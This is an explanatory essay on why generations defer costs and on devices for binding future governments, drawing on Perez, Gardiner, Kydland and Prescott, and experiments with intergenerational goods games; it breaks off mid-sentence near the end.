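# Cross-generational collective action on climate change, asteroid impact and AI safety, and how to bind future governments

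## What the dilemma is and the terms it needs

A cross-generational dilemma arises when each generation gains by leaving a burden to its successors, although sustained effort across generations would leave most of them better off. The idea comes partly from the economics of public goods and partly from constitutional law, and writers apply it to dangers that no government can remove within its term. Britain's oldest nuclear sites are a clear example of such a burden being passed on.

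The engineers who built those sites from the 1950s onwards did not design them for dismantling or for managing the waste they produced. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body now clearing them up, put the remaining cost at £271.7 billion and the end of the work at 2145 in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). Much of the recent growth in that cost estimate comes from a better idea of what the work costs. For Sellafield, the largest site, the forecast in the National Audit Office's *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024) was £136 billion as of March 2024. Two years later the Authority's figure was £190.7 billion, in somewhat later prices.

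Some of the growth, though, comes from deferral, which means taking a benefit or avoiding a cost now so that the burden falls on successors. The subsidiary that dismantles old power stations such as Sizewell A assumed less funding in the early years of its plan, put work off, and moved the date for clearing its last site from 2110 to 2130. Twenty more years of security, safety staff and repairs on exposed coasts help to add £5.9 billion to the bill. Yet the same change reduced the subsidiary's liability in the accounts by £0.5 billion, because of discounting, which counts a future pound for less than a present one. At a rate of 3% a year, roughly what the Treasury prescribes for the distant future, a pound due in 80 years counts for about nine pence. It is unclear whether the delay wrongs anyone, because the money saved now might go into something that benefits people in the 2120s even more,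 though they have no say in the decision.

### Perez's argument

The legal scholar Oren Perez gave the problem a general form in Verfassungsblog's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022), a short post on a site for constitutional lawyers. It formed part of a debate that August on longtermism and the law. Another contribution, Verfassungsblog's *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), describes legal longtermism as the claim that law and legal institutions ought to protect the far future. Perez's argument needs less than that. It needs only a task that outlasts the government that begins it, and it runs as follows:

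1. Some public problems have no immediate solution. Only continuous effort by successive governments, and by the citizens who pay for it, will deal with them.
2. In these cases the present generation has an incentive to "defect", the game theorist's word for not doing one's share. It leaves later generations the cost of dealing with risks that it created.
3. The way out is a credible contract between generations, one that commits the present government and later ones to a common course.
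4. Without such a contract, present voters may refuse to make sacrifices, since they expect later generations to escape their part of the deal for a short-term gain. Politicians who fear for those votes then drop the policy.

Each generation has a motive to defer action, and support for action today depends on what people expect governments to do in the future. Perez treats these two claims as parts of one problem, but either can be true without the other.

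The nuclear sites show that the first claim can hold without the second. Putting off the clearance of old power stations saves money in the 2020s whatever the governments of the 2110s do. If anything, a guarantee that they will finish the job makes it easier to leave it to them. A hypothetical rail tunnel that takes three governments to dig shows how the second claim can hold without the first. Each government wants the tunnel and none gains by waiting. But half a tunnel is worthless, so voters who suspect that the third government will cancel it have good reason not to pay for the first stretch.

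The difference affects what a commitment can achieve. A law that binds only later governments may reassure the voters in the tunnel case, but it does not make a present government act if it would rather wait. Perez's third step would commit the present government too, though a government that wants to defer has little reason to agree. His second claim is the more tentative of the two. He writes that the prospect of evasion "may undermine" present motivation, and offers no survey or experiment to show that it does.

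### The ordinary dilemma, and what time changes

Perez's word "defect" comes from the ordinary collective action dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating. Two towns share a lake, and each can build a sewage works at a cost of 3. Each works makes the water cleaner, which is worth 2 to each town. The table shows the net results, with Town A's first.

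| | Town B builds | Town B does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **Town A builds** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Town A does not build** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Town B builds, Town A gets 1 by building and 2 by holding back. If Town B does not build, Town A loses 1 by building and gets 0 by holding back. Town A does better by 1 if it holds back in either case, and the same is true of Town B. Both therefore hold back and get 0, when each would have got 1 if both had built.

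Real towns often escape this dilemma because they can talk and sign a contract. If they face the same choice every year, each can also respond to the other's failure to pay by not paying either. If a contract fines a town 2 for not building, then not building yields at most 0, and building is better by 1 whatever the other town does.

Now suppose that the players are successive generations, and that each can give up 3 units of its resources to do work worth 4 to the next. If all of them contribute, every generation after the first receives 4 and gives up 3, for a net gain of 1. The first gives up 3 and receives nothing, which is why the definition above requires only *most* generations to be better off. But each generation keeps the 4 it inherited whether or not it contributes, and its successors cannot fine it or withhold what it already has. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has built a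 model on this asymmetry. The asymmetry is weaker when generations overlap, because old and young can still bargain with one another.

### Credible commitment and time inconsistency

The fine in the lake example works because somebody outside the two towns will collect it. Such enforcement is central to a credible commitment, which is a promise that others expect to be kept because whoever holds power at the time either could not break it or would lose a lot by doing so. A commitment device is any legal, financial, physical or digital arrangement that makes it harder for a successor to abandon a policy or increases what the successor would lose by abandoning it.

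States have trouble binding themselves because they usually make and enforce their own rules. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, discusses the old comparison between a constitution and Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The political equivalent of the ropes is not obvious. A popular president may have every immediate reason to ignore a constitutional limit, and the text alone cannot stop him. The limit holds only if something makes powerful people unwilling or unable to break it.

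Entrenchment is the best-known attempt to bind future governments. It means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary rule, for example by putting it in a constitution that a simple majority cannot amend. Perez sees several weaknesses in constitutional entrenchment: it uses up scarce political capital, later majorities may still get around it, and it applies only within one country. He looks instead to devices outside constitutions, from climate statutes to software. Entrenchment is also different from credibility. A government can ignore an entrenched rule that nobody enforces, and an ordinary statute may last for decades because repealing it would lose too many votes.

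A promise can also fail without greed or a change of mind. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government may abandon its own best plan even though its aims have not changed. This problem is called time inconsistency, and it occurs when the plan that was best when announced is no longer best for the decision-maker when the time comes to carry it out.

Their everyday example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will not build dams or levees, and if people believed this, they would stay away. But once houses are standing, protecting them is worth the money. People can foresee this, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up levees. The government has acted sensibly at every point, yet it ends up with the settlement it wanted to prevent. In this case, a law against building on the plain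 is a simple solution.

The mathematics is short. Let S be the social good, x₁ and x₂ what citizens do in the first and second periods, and π₂ the government's policy in the second. The functions X₁ and X₂ give citizens' decisions as they respond to policy. A government that waits until the second period chooses π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan, seen from the start, requires that the same expression *plus one more term* equal zero:

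(∂X₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The extra term measures how the expected policy changes what citizens do beforehand, which in the example is whether they build houses. By the second period citizens have already made that choice, so the government no longer has a reason to count the term. The two plans are the same only if the term is zero, as it is when citizens ignore future policy.

The result surprised economists because it requires so few assumptions. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it arises even in a society of identical households, where no group can gain at another's expense. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when the two men received the Nobel prize in economics, adds that unforeseen shocks are not the cause either. The paper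 recommends treating present and future policymakers as separate players in a game, each of whom must anticipate the next.

That is close to Perez's second claim. Kydland and Prescott trace the problem to the fact that nothing makes future policymakers consider how their choices affect the decisions people make today. Just as the house-builders expect the government to break its promise about levees, voters can foresee that a costly long-term policy will end, so they decline to pay for it.

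Still, time inconsistency is only one reason a successor might stop. A new government may have different aims, or it may want to defer in its turn. The reason affects how easily one can justify binding it. A government that shares its predecessor's aims could agree that everyone would have done better under a binding rule, whereas one with other aims is just being overruled by people who have left office. There may also be good reasons to stop, and a rigid rule blocks those along with the bad ones. In a version of the flood story told in the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, a river that seldom floods sweeps away people's homes, and a rule of no bailouts, ever, leaves these innocent victims without government help.

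### Birth cohorts and successive governments

In this debate, *generation* can mean either a birth cohort (people born around the same time) or one of a series of governments. Perez uses both senses, writing of a generation that defects and of future governments that must be held to a contract. The nuclear clean-up involves both. Its latest spending settlement runs only to 2029/30, and the work will pass through about two dozen parliaments before 2145, even if each lasts a full five years. A child born in 2026 would be 104 when the last of the old power stations is due to be cleared.

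Successive governments govern largely the same people. Voters who paid for a policy under one government are usually still alive to punish the next for dropping it. Parties that lose office also tend to return, so each has some reason to respect the other's projects in the hope of the same treatment. This restores part of what the two towns had. A government can be tempted to defer even without any selfishness between young and old, because a minister who delays may be leaving the expense to the same citizens who elected her, six years later.

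Distant cohorts have none of these protections. They cannot vote or retaliate, and they cannot hold the earlier cohort to account in a later election. The objection to binding them is also stronger. The political theorist Jörg Tremmel starts from the principle that people who live under a constitution should be able to influence it, and then points out that the people, as a political body, do not consist of the same persons over time. A rule that binds the next government constrains representatives of voters who could have opposed it when it passed, but a century later it constrains people who never had that chance.

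So evidence about one kind of successor may not apply to the other. A finding that voters trust the next government to continue a policy is weak evidence of whether anyone will maintain it for a hundred years.

### The three dangers and the questions to ask

Perez names three archetypal problems that call for cooperation across generations.

Climate change is the warming caused by greenhouse gases, mainly the carbon dioxide that people release by burning coal, oil and gas. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, and much of it stays there for centuries. Limiting the warming requires replacing fuels, machines and buildings over several decades, and many climate laws set targets for 2050.

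An asteroid impact is the collision of a large body from space with the Earth. Preventing one requires finding and tracking such bodies and, if one is on course to hit, changing its path in time. Very large impacts are rare, and the search for objects that could cause them relies on telescopes that need continued funding.

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether people misuse a system or the system acts in ways its developers did not intend. It includes technical research, testing and regulation. Perez is most concerned with systems far more capable than humans.

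Anyone designing or judging a commitment to address one of these dangers needs to answer the following questions in order, because a "no" to an early one can make later ones pointless or change what they mean.

1. Who are the successors: later governments, later cohorts, or both?
2. Does the present generation gain by deferring, and would a continued effort leave most generations better off? If not, the problem may still be serious, but it is not a cross-generational dilemma.
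3. Would more people support the policy now if they expected later governments to continue it? If they would not, binding those governments might still protect the policy, but it will win no votes today.
4. What would lead a successor to stop: time inconsistency, different aims, or a wish to defer in its turn?
5. Which device would make stopping costly for that particular successor, and who would enforce it?
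6. When should successors be free to change or end the commitment, and who decides that the time has come?

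## Testing whether a problem rewards deferral

Whether a generation gains by deferring depends on who benefits from its actions, who bears the burdens, and how long the burdens take to arrive. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has written about this since 2001, mostly in relation to climate change. His model is a convenient starting point because it is extreme. Real problems differ from it in several ways, and each difference suggests a reason why people might restrain themselves.

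### Gardiner's model

Gardiner gave the bare model the name "pure intergenerational problem" in 2003. He calls the danger it illustrates the "tyranny of the contemporary", and he regards it as a standing threat to any society, much as the tyranny of the majority is to a democracy. Gardiner (2022), in *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, sets out these assumptions:

1. Groups of people live one after another, and nobody belongs to two groups, so generations never overlap.
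2. Each group cares only about what happens in its own time.
3. A group can affect later groups but not earlier ones.
4. Each group can engage in "front-loaded" activities, which benefit it now and burden later groups. The benefits are modest and the burdens severe.
5. Nothing else about the situation interferes.

Under these assumptions, each group engages in the front-loaded activity because it wants the benefit and, given what it cares about, has no reason to abstain. The burdens accumulate, so the second group bears those passed on by one predecessor and the fourth bears those passed on by three.

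People can meet the second assumption without being selfish. A government that burns cheap coal to lift its own poor out of poverty may be very generous to everyone now alive and still fit the model. A generation that lets a sea wall crumble also fits, because Gardiner counts neglect among the activities. He also predicts what people with such motives will do, which is a separate question from whether it is rational for them to do it, so a critic who rejects the economist's idea of rationality has not yet answered him.

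### A worked example

Suppose each generation gains 10 units by polluting but does 15 units of harm to each of the next two generations. The table shows the results if every generation pollutes and if none does.

| Generation | Own gain | Harm inherited | Net result if all pollute | Net result if all abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Second | 10 | 15 | −5 | 0 |
| Third and every later one | 10 | 30 | −20 | 0 |

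Every generation from the second onwards would be better off if all had abstained, but the second still pollutes. The first has already done its 15 of harm by the time the second can choose, so the second ends with −5 if it pollutes and −15 if it does not. The third ends with −20 if it pollutes and −30 if it does not. Polluting leaves each of them 10 better off, whatever earlier generations did or later ones will do.

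More generally, if polluting is worth *b* to a generation and does *h* of harm to each of the next *k*, then each generation ends with *b* − *kh* once the harm has built up. This is below zero whenever the total harm exceeds the gain. With a gain of 10 and two generations affected, any harm above 5 to each creates a dilemma. In Gardiner's own version, the harm reaches every later generation, so the losses keep growing. With a gain of 10 and a harm of 15 from each earlier generation, the tenth generation would end with 10 − (9 × 15) = −125.

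The first generation has nothing to gain from any agreement to abstain, since it gets 10 if it pollutes and 0 if everybody abstains. Its successors might be willing to pay it more than 10 to stop, but they cannot send anything back in time. Starting the agreement with the second generation doesn't help either. That generation would give up 10, get nothing in return, and still bear the 15 of harm from its predecessor. The same is true of every later generation if the agreement starts with it.

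### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

The two towns on the lake faced a prisoner's dilemma, which Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, compares with the problem between generations. In both, each party is tempted not to cooperate. Both towns were better off if both built, but the first generation does better if every generation pollutes than if all abstain. Every later generation is better off if all abstain.

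That exception rules out the usual solution, an enforced contract. Both towns wanted a contract, and a fine was enough to make them keep it. Between generations, the party that must act first does not want a contract, and the parties that would want one do not exist yet. Gardiner regards the obstacle in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma as largely practical, since people can build institutions to impose sanctions or rely on their other dealings with one another. People who never live at the same time cannot use either remedy.

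He adds that the first generation's refusal has a domino effect, because later generations have no reason to comply if their predecessors did not. In the example, though, later generations have no self-interested reason to comply even if their predecessors did. The domino effect matters more for people with a sense of fairness, who would do their share if their predecessors had done theirs.

People can misjudge a climate treaty if they confuse the problem between countries with the problem between generations. Analysts often describe climate change as a prisoner's dilemma between countries, which assumes that each government represents its citizens in perpetuity. If governments mostly represent the people now alive, they may agree on a treaty that solves the problem those people have with one another. Gardiner points out that this treaty would probably demand much smaller cuts in emissions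 than one that took later generations into account. So a successful negotiation is not evidence that governments have dealt with the intergenerational problem. Gardiner also raises the possibility that the prisoner's dilemma description is popular partly because it suits the present generation.

### When generations overlap

The first assumption is plainly false of birth cohorts, since old and young people live alongside each other for decades. The philosopher Joseph Heath argued in 1997, and again in 2013, that this overlap makes cooperation possible even between people who never meet. *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation* (Heath 2025) restates his argument, which relies on a result in game theory called the folk theorem. The theorem is roughly that players who face the same dilemma repeatedly can sustain cooperation if they care enough about later rounds, because they can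 punish anyone who defects. In one version, the players overlap, with new ones replacing old ones as the game goes on. Cooperation can then take the form of indirect reciprocity, in which the person who repays a favour need not be the person who received it.

In 2013, Heath used the example of a pay-as-you-go pension, in which today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Suppose that supporting the old costs each working generation 3, and that support in its own old age is worth 5 to it, because money matters more to people who can no longer earn. The rule is that workers support the old unless the old refused to support pensioners who had themselves kept the rule. A generation that pays ends up 2 ahead, while one that refuses saves 3 but loses 5. The next generation gains by carrying out the punishment, since it keeps its own 3 and is still entitled to support under the rule, so no outside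 court is needed to enforce it.

Corvino (2022), in *Why we need future generations*, accepts Heath's model but objects that the arrangement can fail if the population shrinks. If each generation were half the size of the one before, every worker would have to support two pensioners at a cost of 6, in return for a pension worth 5. Workers would do better to refuse and save for themselves.

Pensions are also a poor model for pollution because the young pay the old, so a generation that cheats the old can be cheated in turn when it retires. Pollution and public debt pass a burden from old to young, so only a generation older than the cheats could punish them, and it may no longer be able to. Corvino imagines a grandmother whose daughter is squandering money that the granddaughter will need. The grandmother can threaten to disinherit her daughter, but the threat stops working once she has handed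 over the inheritance or died.

Heath now writes that his choice of pensions as an example proved "somewhat fraught", because the schemes turned out to be more complicated than he had realised. Of the three systems of cooperation within an ordinary pension, he counts only the retirement system as cooperation between generations. The other two pool the risks of long life and of poor investments among members of the same cohort.

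In 2003 the economist Antonio Rangel suggested getting round the problem of direction by linking the two flows, so that the young support the old only if the old have invested in the young. Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, gives a household version of a similar idea. If you don't set aside £10,000 for your nephew, your daughter will keep her time and money for her own old age instead of looking after you. As long as buying care would cost you more than £10,000, you lose by keeping the money. In a sense your nephew can punish you, even if you are never alive at the same time.

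The same link would stop the pollution in the worked example if support in old age were worth 12 and a polluting generation lost it, because that generation would gain 10 from polluting and lose 12. But the young would have to follow through and cut the pensions of people who had harmed them, and pensioners could vote against the cuts. The link is also weaker when the harm arrives late. If it falls on people a century away, the workers who could punish the polluters lose nothing by letting them off, unless they expect their own successors to punish them for it. A long chain of such expectations may hold in a model, but it could break if one generation failed to punish.

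Gardiner thinks overlap between generations complicates the problem without resolving it. That seems right for harm that takes a century to arrive, but less convincing for harm that falls on the next cohort, which will be voting and paying taxes while those who caused it are still alive. Philosophers still disagree about this, and Gentile (2026), in *Justice Across Generations*, finds the relationship between reciprocity and justice across generations more contested than people commonly assume.

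### What the living gain from the unborn

Corvino's own reply to Gardiner is that later generations can affect earlier ones. People who do not exist yet benefit those now living, he argues, because the expectation that they *will* exist supports much of today's economy. One of his examples is the Channel Tunnel, which more than 15,000 workers helped build between 1988 and 1994. It cost £9.5 billion, 80% of which its owners borrowed, and the company did not pay a dividend until 2009. Lenders and shareholders were counting on fares from people who had not been born when the project was approved, so in a sense the unborn helped to pay the workers' wages. Corporate research and government bonds rely on similar expectations.

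To show how far ahead this reaches, Corvino supposes astronomers discover that the sun will explode in 2100. People of working age in 2070 would struggle to borrow with only 30 years left, and they would have less reason to repay their predecessors' debts. An investor in 2040 could foresee that she might be unable to sell a bond in 2070, so she would spend her money instead of buying one. The news would therefore harm people who expect to die long before the explosion.

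He concludes from this that the living have a selfish reason to leave their successors well enough off to continue the projects they inherit. He calls this level of welfare "transgenerational sufficiency". He adds the condition that the living must not give up more to provide it than they gain from expecting their projects to continue.

The condition is harder to meet than it first appears. The present generation may gain far more than 10 from expecting successors of some kind, but the condition depends on how much of that gain it loses by polluting. If the prospect of poorer successors reduces the value of today's investments by 4, polluting still leaves the present generation 6 better off.

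Corvino raises a version of this difficulty himself. People in a world that has warmed by 2°C could presumably still continue most of the projects they inherit, so the living might have no selfish reason to pay for a limit of 1.5°C. He answers that nobody can tell in advance which projects poorer successors would abandon, and that this uncertainty puts all long-term investment at risk. He cites forecasts of lower incomes and more company defaults in a warmer world. These forecasts are relevant, but they do not show that investors today already lose enough from the prospect of a warmer world to make restraint worth its cost. The living also face a free-rider problem, because a factory owner benefits from general confidence in the future whether or not he cuts his own emissions.

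The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people depend on their successors in a different way, because many activities would lose their value for people who knew nobody would come after them. A cancer researcher, for instance, may not expect to find a cure herself but hopes others will finish the work. Corvino doubts that this is the main reason people need successors. He imagines a researcher who alone knows that a virus has made everyone infertile. She has lost the larger purpose of her work but still has her salary, her colleagues' respect and the pleasure of solving problems, so she may well carry on. Once the public finds out, her funding disappears and she stops.

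Both arguments give people alive today a strong reason to want successors to exist but a weaker reason to spare them moderate harm, so the arguments apply best to extinction or general collapse.

### Concern for descendants

The assumption that people care only about their own time is also false of most parents. In the worked example, suppose a generation weighs each successor's loss at a fraction *w* of an equal loss of its own. It then weighs a loss of 30*w* from polluting against a gain of 10, so it abstains only if *w* is more than one third. In general, *w* must exceed *b*/*kh*, so longer-lasting harm requires less concern for each successor. If the harm of 15 per generation reached ten generations, a weight of just over one fifteenth would be enough.

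This assumes that people care equally about everyone affected. If they care only about their children's losses, they ignore half the harm, and the weight must exceed two thirds. People can also care about their grandchildren through their children. In *Intergenerational Pure Altruism*, Galperti and Strulovici use "pure" for concern about descendants' overall well-being, which includes the descendants' own altruism, and "direct" for concern about all descendants in their own right. Suppose parents care about their children's overall well-being, and the children care about theirs in the same way. The grandchildren's loss then counts at *w* × *w*, and the condition becomes *w* + *w*² > 2/3, so a weight of about 46% is enough.

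These thresholds assume that a generation decides as a single body, but each family decides for itself. If a million families share the gains from polluting, a family that abstains gives up its whole share, while its grandchildren get only about a millionth of the benefit of its restraint. The family would help them more by saving money for them. Even a generation of devoted parents may therefore go on polluting unless a government restrains them all. Experiments can test how much weight people actually give to later groups.

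### The Paradox of Doom

People may also care less about their descendants because they doubt there will be any. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that a higher risk of human extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

Their model starts with two risks. *M* is the chance in each period, say a year, that humanity becomes extinct, and *m* is the chance that an individual dies in that year if humanity survives. Let *u*(*c*ₜ) be the satisfaction that people get from what they consume in year *t*. A selfish person's expected lifetime satisfaction is

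Σ (1 − *M*)ᵗ (1 − *m*)ᵗ *u*(*c*ₜ).

Each further year of waiting multiplies the weight of a benefit by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), because the person must survive both risks to enjoy it. For a family line of constant size, whose members value their descendants' consumption as much as their own, the sum is

Σ (1 − *M*)ᵗ *u*(*c*ₜ).

The individual risk *m* has disappeared because a child replaces each person who dies, but the extinction risk *M* remains because extinction would kill the children too. At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a benefit 100 years away keeps about 90% of its weight. It keeps 37% at a risk of 1% a year and 13% at 2%.

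In the worked example, extinction risk can make even a fully altruistic generation pollute. Suppose generations are 30 years apart and the present one counts its successors' losses exactly as its own if they come to exist. At an extinction risk of 1% a year, the expected harm from polluting is about 19, which exceeds the gain of 10, so the present generation abstains. At 3% a year, it cares about its successors just as much, but they are less likely to exist, so the expected harm falls to about 8 and it pollutes. It switches at roughly 2.6% a year.

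The result assumes that both risks are constant over time and that an individual's chance of dying does not depend on age. The model also leaves out every other reason for discounting the future. The formula uses the risk that people *believe* they face, and Growiec and Prettner think that political decisions currently treat the risk of extinction as roughly zero. If people knew the date on which humanity would end, only the individual risk would affect the rate at which an individual discounts, and the date would have no effect. The paper is theoretical and does not test whether people who fear extinction invest less.

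The paper allows one exception. People might approve an intervention if they believed it would lower the risk, since they could then lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. How far this exception applies depends on the intervention. Suppose each year of survival is worth 1 to the family line, so that its expected total is 1/*M*. This is 100 at a risk of 1% a year and 50 at a risk of 2%. A measure that permanently cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points adds 11 if the risk starts at 1%, but less than 3 if it starts at 2%. The greater danger makes this measure less attractive, as the paradox predicts. A measure that brings the risk down to 0.1%, wherever it started, adds 900 in the first case and 950 in the second, so the greater danger makes people willing to pay more for it.

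The paradox is therefore strongest for small reductions in a large, permanent risk. On this model, a warning with no convincing remedy could make people less willing to pay, though this does not imply that warnings are always self-defeating.

### Five questions to ask of any problem

The following questions help decide whether a real problem rewards deferral. Each is worth asking separately for governments and for birth cohorts, because the answers may differ.

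1. **Who creates the risk?** If the people now living create it through something they enjoy, the problem resembles the worked example. If nature creates it, deferral means failing to pay for protection, and the danger may strike the generation that refused to pay. A defence that costs 10 and prevents an expected loss of 15 within the payers' own lifetimes is worth buying even for people who care nothing about their successors.

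2. **When does the harm fall?** A generation gains by deferring only if enough of the harm arrives after its time. In the worked example it would stop polluting if more than 10 of the 30 fell on itself. Harm that is 15 years away lies beyond the term of most governments but within the lifetime of most voters.

3. **Does delay raise the cost?** Gardiner explains how it can. The danger itself grows while people wait, and they meanwhile invest in more of the equipment that causes it, which makes a later change more expensive. If they wait too long, a later generation may be in such trouble that it has to harm its own successors to protect itself. But a rising cost has to be compared with what the money could earn in the meantime. At 3% a year, £100 grows to about £243 in 30 years. If a job that costs £100 today will cost £180 then, a generation that waits and leaves the fund to its successors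 has done them a favour. If the job will cost £400, it has not. A generation that waits and spends the money has passed on the cost in either case.

4. **Will successors be richer or better equipped?** If a loss of 15 matters to a much richer generation only as much as a loss of 5 would matter today, the total harm in the worked example is no greater than the gain, and the case for abstaining largely disappears. A forecast of wealth must already allow for the damage, though. It must also allow for what Gardiner calls a "squandering generation", which inherits a thriving society and runs it down for the sake of its own consumption and leisure. Better tools are no help if the harm has become irreversible by the time they arrive.

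5. **Can successors reward or punish?** Voters can punish a government within a few years, and workers can do the same to pensioners who depend on them. Investors lose money if the next generation cannot pay its debts. People born a century from now can do so only through a chain of generations that each expect the next to enforce the rule. Where the likely reward or punishment outweighs the gain from deferring, people will hold back without a new commitment device, and it may be enough to protect the arrangement that already restrains them.

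## What experiments show about why people fail the next generation

People may leave a cost to the next generation because they don't care about it. But people who do care can do the same if they expect others alive today to take more than their share, or a later generation to waste whatever they save. The remedy depends on the cause. If people distrust their contemporaries, a rule that binds everyone now alive may be enough. A guarantee about later governments reassures only people who distrust their successors. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by having strangers play the roles of successive generations for small sums of money.

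### Individual choice and binding votes

Several of these experiments use the intergenerational goods game, in which groups of players take turns drawing on a common pool that renews for the next group only if the current group doesn't take too much. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced the game with US residents recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs. Players received 50 cents for taking part and up to a dollar more, depending on their own and earlier players' choices.

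Each generation had five members and a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the five together took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next generation. If they took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance that another would follow, so a chain lasted five generations on average. A chain that always took 50 would earn 250 units on average, while one whose first generation took everything would earn 100. Still, a player who cared only about money would take 20, because her pay did not depend on what happened to the pool afterwards.

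When players chose individually, 68% of them took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Yet of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, only four were full for that generation, two for the third and none for the fourth. In most groups, a minority of heavy takers had emptied the pool.

Hauser and colleagues then tried median voting. Each of the five members proposed an amount to take, and everyone received the middle proposal. With the same pool and the same 80% chance of continuing, all 20 pools survived in every generation. Selfish players would have voted for 20 units each, so the result depended on a majority willing to give something up.

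Voting helped because a majority could overrule the heavy takers. Everybody in the group also received the same amount, so people no longer had to fear that others would exploit their restraint. The share of players who proposed 10 or less rose to 88%.

A rough calculation gives the size of the first effect alone. If 68% of people hold back and groups form at random, the chance that all five members hold back is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. Under median voting only three of the five need to hold back, and the chance of that is about 81%, or about 99% if 88% of people hold back. The voting rule would therefore have saved roughly four pools in five in each generation even if it had reassured nobody. It restrains people who are indifferent to their successors, as long as they are a minority.

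Voting also worked fairly well in harder versions of the game, where the experimenters made a further generation less likely or lowered the safe limit to 40 or 30 units. The pool survived in 71% to 94% of generations, compared with 6% under individual choice in the easier version.

Voting worked much less well when it did not bind everyone. In one treatment, three members had to accept the median of their own three votes, while the other two took whatever they liked. The pool survived in only 32% of generations. Hauser and colleagues also ran simulations that reshuffled the players' real decisions. After 15 simulated generations, 84% of pools survived under full voting and 1.5% under partial voting. They compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which they describe as only partially binding.

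Each generation held its own vote, which bound only the people who cast it, and any generation could have voted to empty the pool. The success of voting is therefore evidence for binding contemporaries, but it does not show whether anyone needs to bind successors.

### Punishment within a generation

There may be no authority that can enforce a vote on a global problem. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) therefore tested whether members of a generation could police one another. They ran the game in the laboratory with 420 students at two German universities. Each session had four successive groups of three.

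Each of the three members of the first group received €10 and decided how much of it to pay into a group account, which returned nothing to anyone in that group. If they paid in at least €15 in total, each member of the next group received €10 and faced the same choice. Otherwise the game ended and later groups got nothing. If the game reached the fourth group, its members received €5 each and made no decision.

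In 18 of the 35 sessions, players could also punish members of their own group after seeing what each had paid in. Each €1 a player spent on punishment took €3 from the person punished, and no player could take more than €6 from any one person. The table shows the share of chains that reached each generation, with Hauser and colleagues' original game for comparison.

| | Second generation | Third generation | Fourth generation |
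|---|---|---|---|
| **Hauser and colleagues, individual choice** | 22% | 11% | 0% |
| **Lohse and Waichman, no punishment** | 29% | 12% | 0% |
| **Lohse and Waichman, punishment** | 56% | 28% | 17% |

The results in the first two rows are very similar, even though one experiment used American online workers and the other used German students playing for higher stakes. In both experiments, 68% of players did their part.

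Punishment raised the share of people who paid from 68% to 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. But a small change in individual behaviour can make a large difference to a group that needs every member to pay. If 68% of people pay their share, all three members of a group will do so about 31% of the time. At 79%, the figure is 49%. The fees and fines for punishment offset the gains from keeping more chains going, and average earnings were not significantly different from those in sessions without it.

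The punishers had nothing to gain, because their own pay was already settled and the people they were defending were strangers in later groups who could not repay them. More than 90% said they punished out of fairness to those groups. They may have described their motives generously in the questionnaire, but they had also paid to punish, which someone indifferent to later groups would have had no obvious reason to do.

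### One decision-maker or three

In both experiments, a player who took too much might not have cared about later groups, or might have assumed that the others in her group would empty the pool anyway. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by removing the other players. Their preprint, *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, reports a game played on tablets at public science events in Montpellier in 2024.

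The resource started at 60 units and renewed fully if a generation took 30 or fewer. In one treatment, each generation was a single person who could take up to 60 units. In the other, it was three people who chose at the same time, without talking, and could take up to 20 each. A unit was worth €0.15 to a person deciding alone and €0.45 to a group member, so taking half the maximum instead of all of it cost each person €4.50 in both treatments.

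The game had five generations. Each player made three choices, one for the first generation, one for the middle three and one for the last, and a random draw then assigned her to a generation. The researchers recruited 371 people and compared 137 who decided alone with 123 who decided in groups of three.

| | One person per generation | Three people per generation |
|---|---|---|
| **Took half or less, first generation** | 97.8% | 69.9% |
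| **Took half or less, second to fourth generations** | 96.4% | 76.4% |
| **Expected life of the resource, in generations** | 4.7 | 1.7 |

The percentages in the right-hand column are for individual choices. A group of three needs restraint from all its members, so its resource is likely to fail sooner even if each person is no more selfish. But this explains little of the gap, most of which arose because people behaved differently in groups. If people in threes had shown the same restraint as people alone, all three would have held back about 94% of the time in the first generation, and the resource would have lasted about 4.2 generations.

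The figure of 1.7 generations is rough. It assumes that the three choices are independent and that a group succeeds only if each member takes 10 or less. Multiplying the reported percentages gives about 1.6, which doesn't affect the argument. The second assumption matters more, because some players took much less than 10 and so made up for others who took more. When Bayle and colleagues ran simulations with the amounts people really took, the resource lasted longer than the simple calculation implied.

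The results are strong evidence that selfishness towards the future is not the main cause of failure, at least in this game. People deciding alone could take the whole resource without hurting anyone in their own generation, yet only about 2% took more than half. In groups of three, about 30% took more than half of what they could. Because people were assigned to treatments at random, the figures imply that at least nine in ten of that 30% would have taken no more than half if they had been alone.

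It is less clear why company had this effect. Distrust is one explanation, and Bayle and colleagues set out a model of it. Let β be the weight that a player gives to preserving the resource, *p* her confidence that her contemporaries will do their part, and *z* the most she can take without pushing the group over the limit. She holds back if

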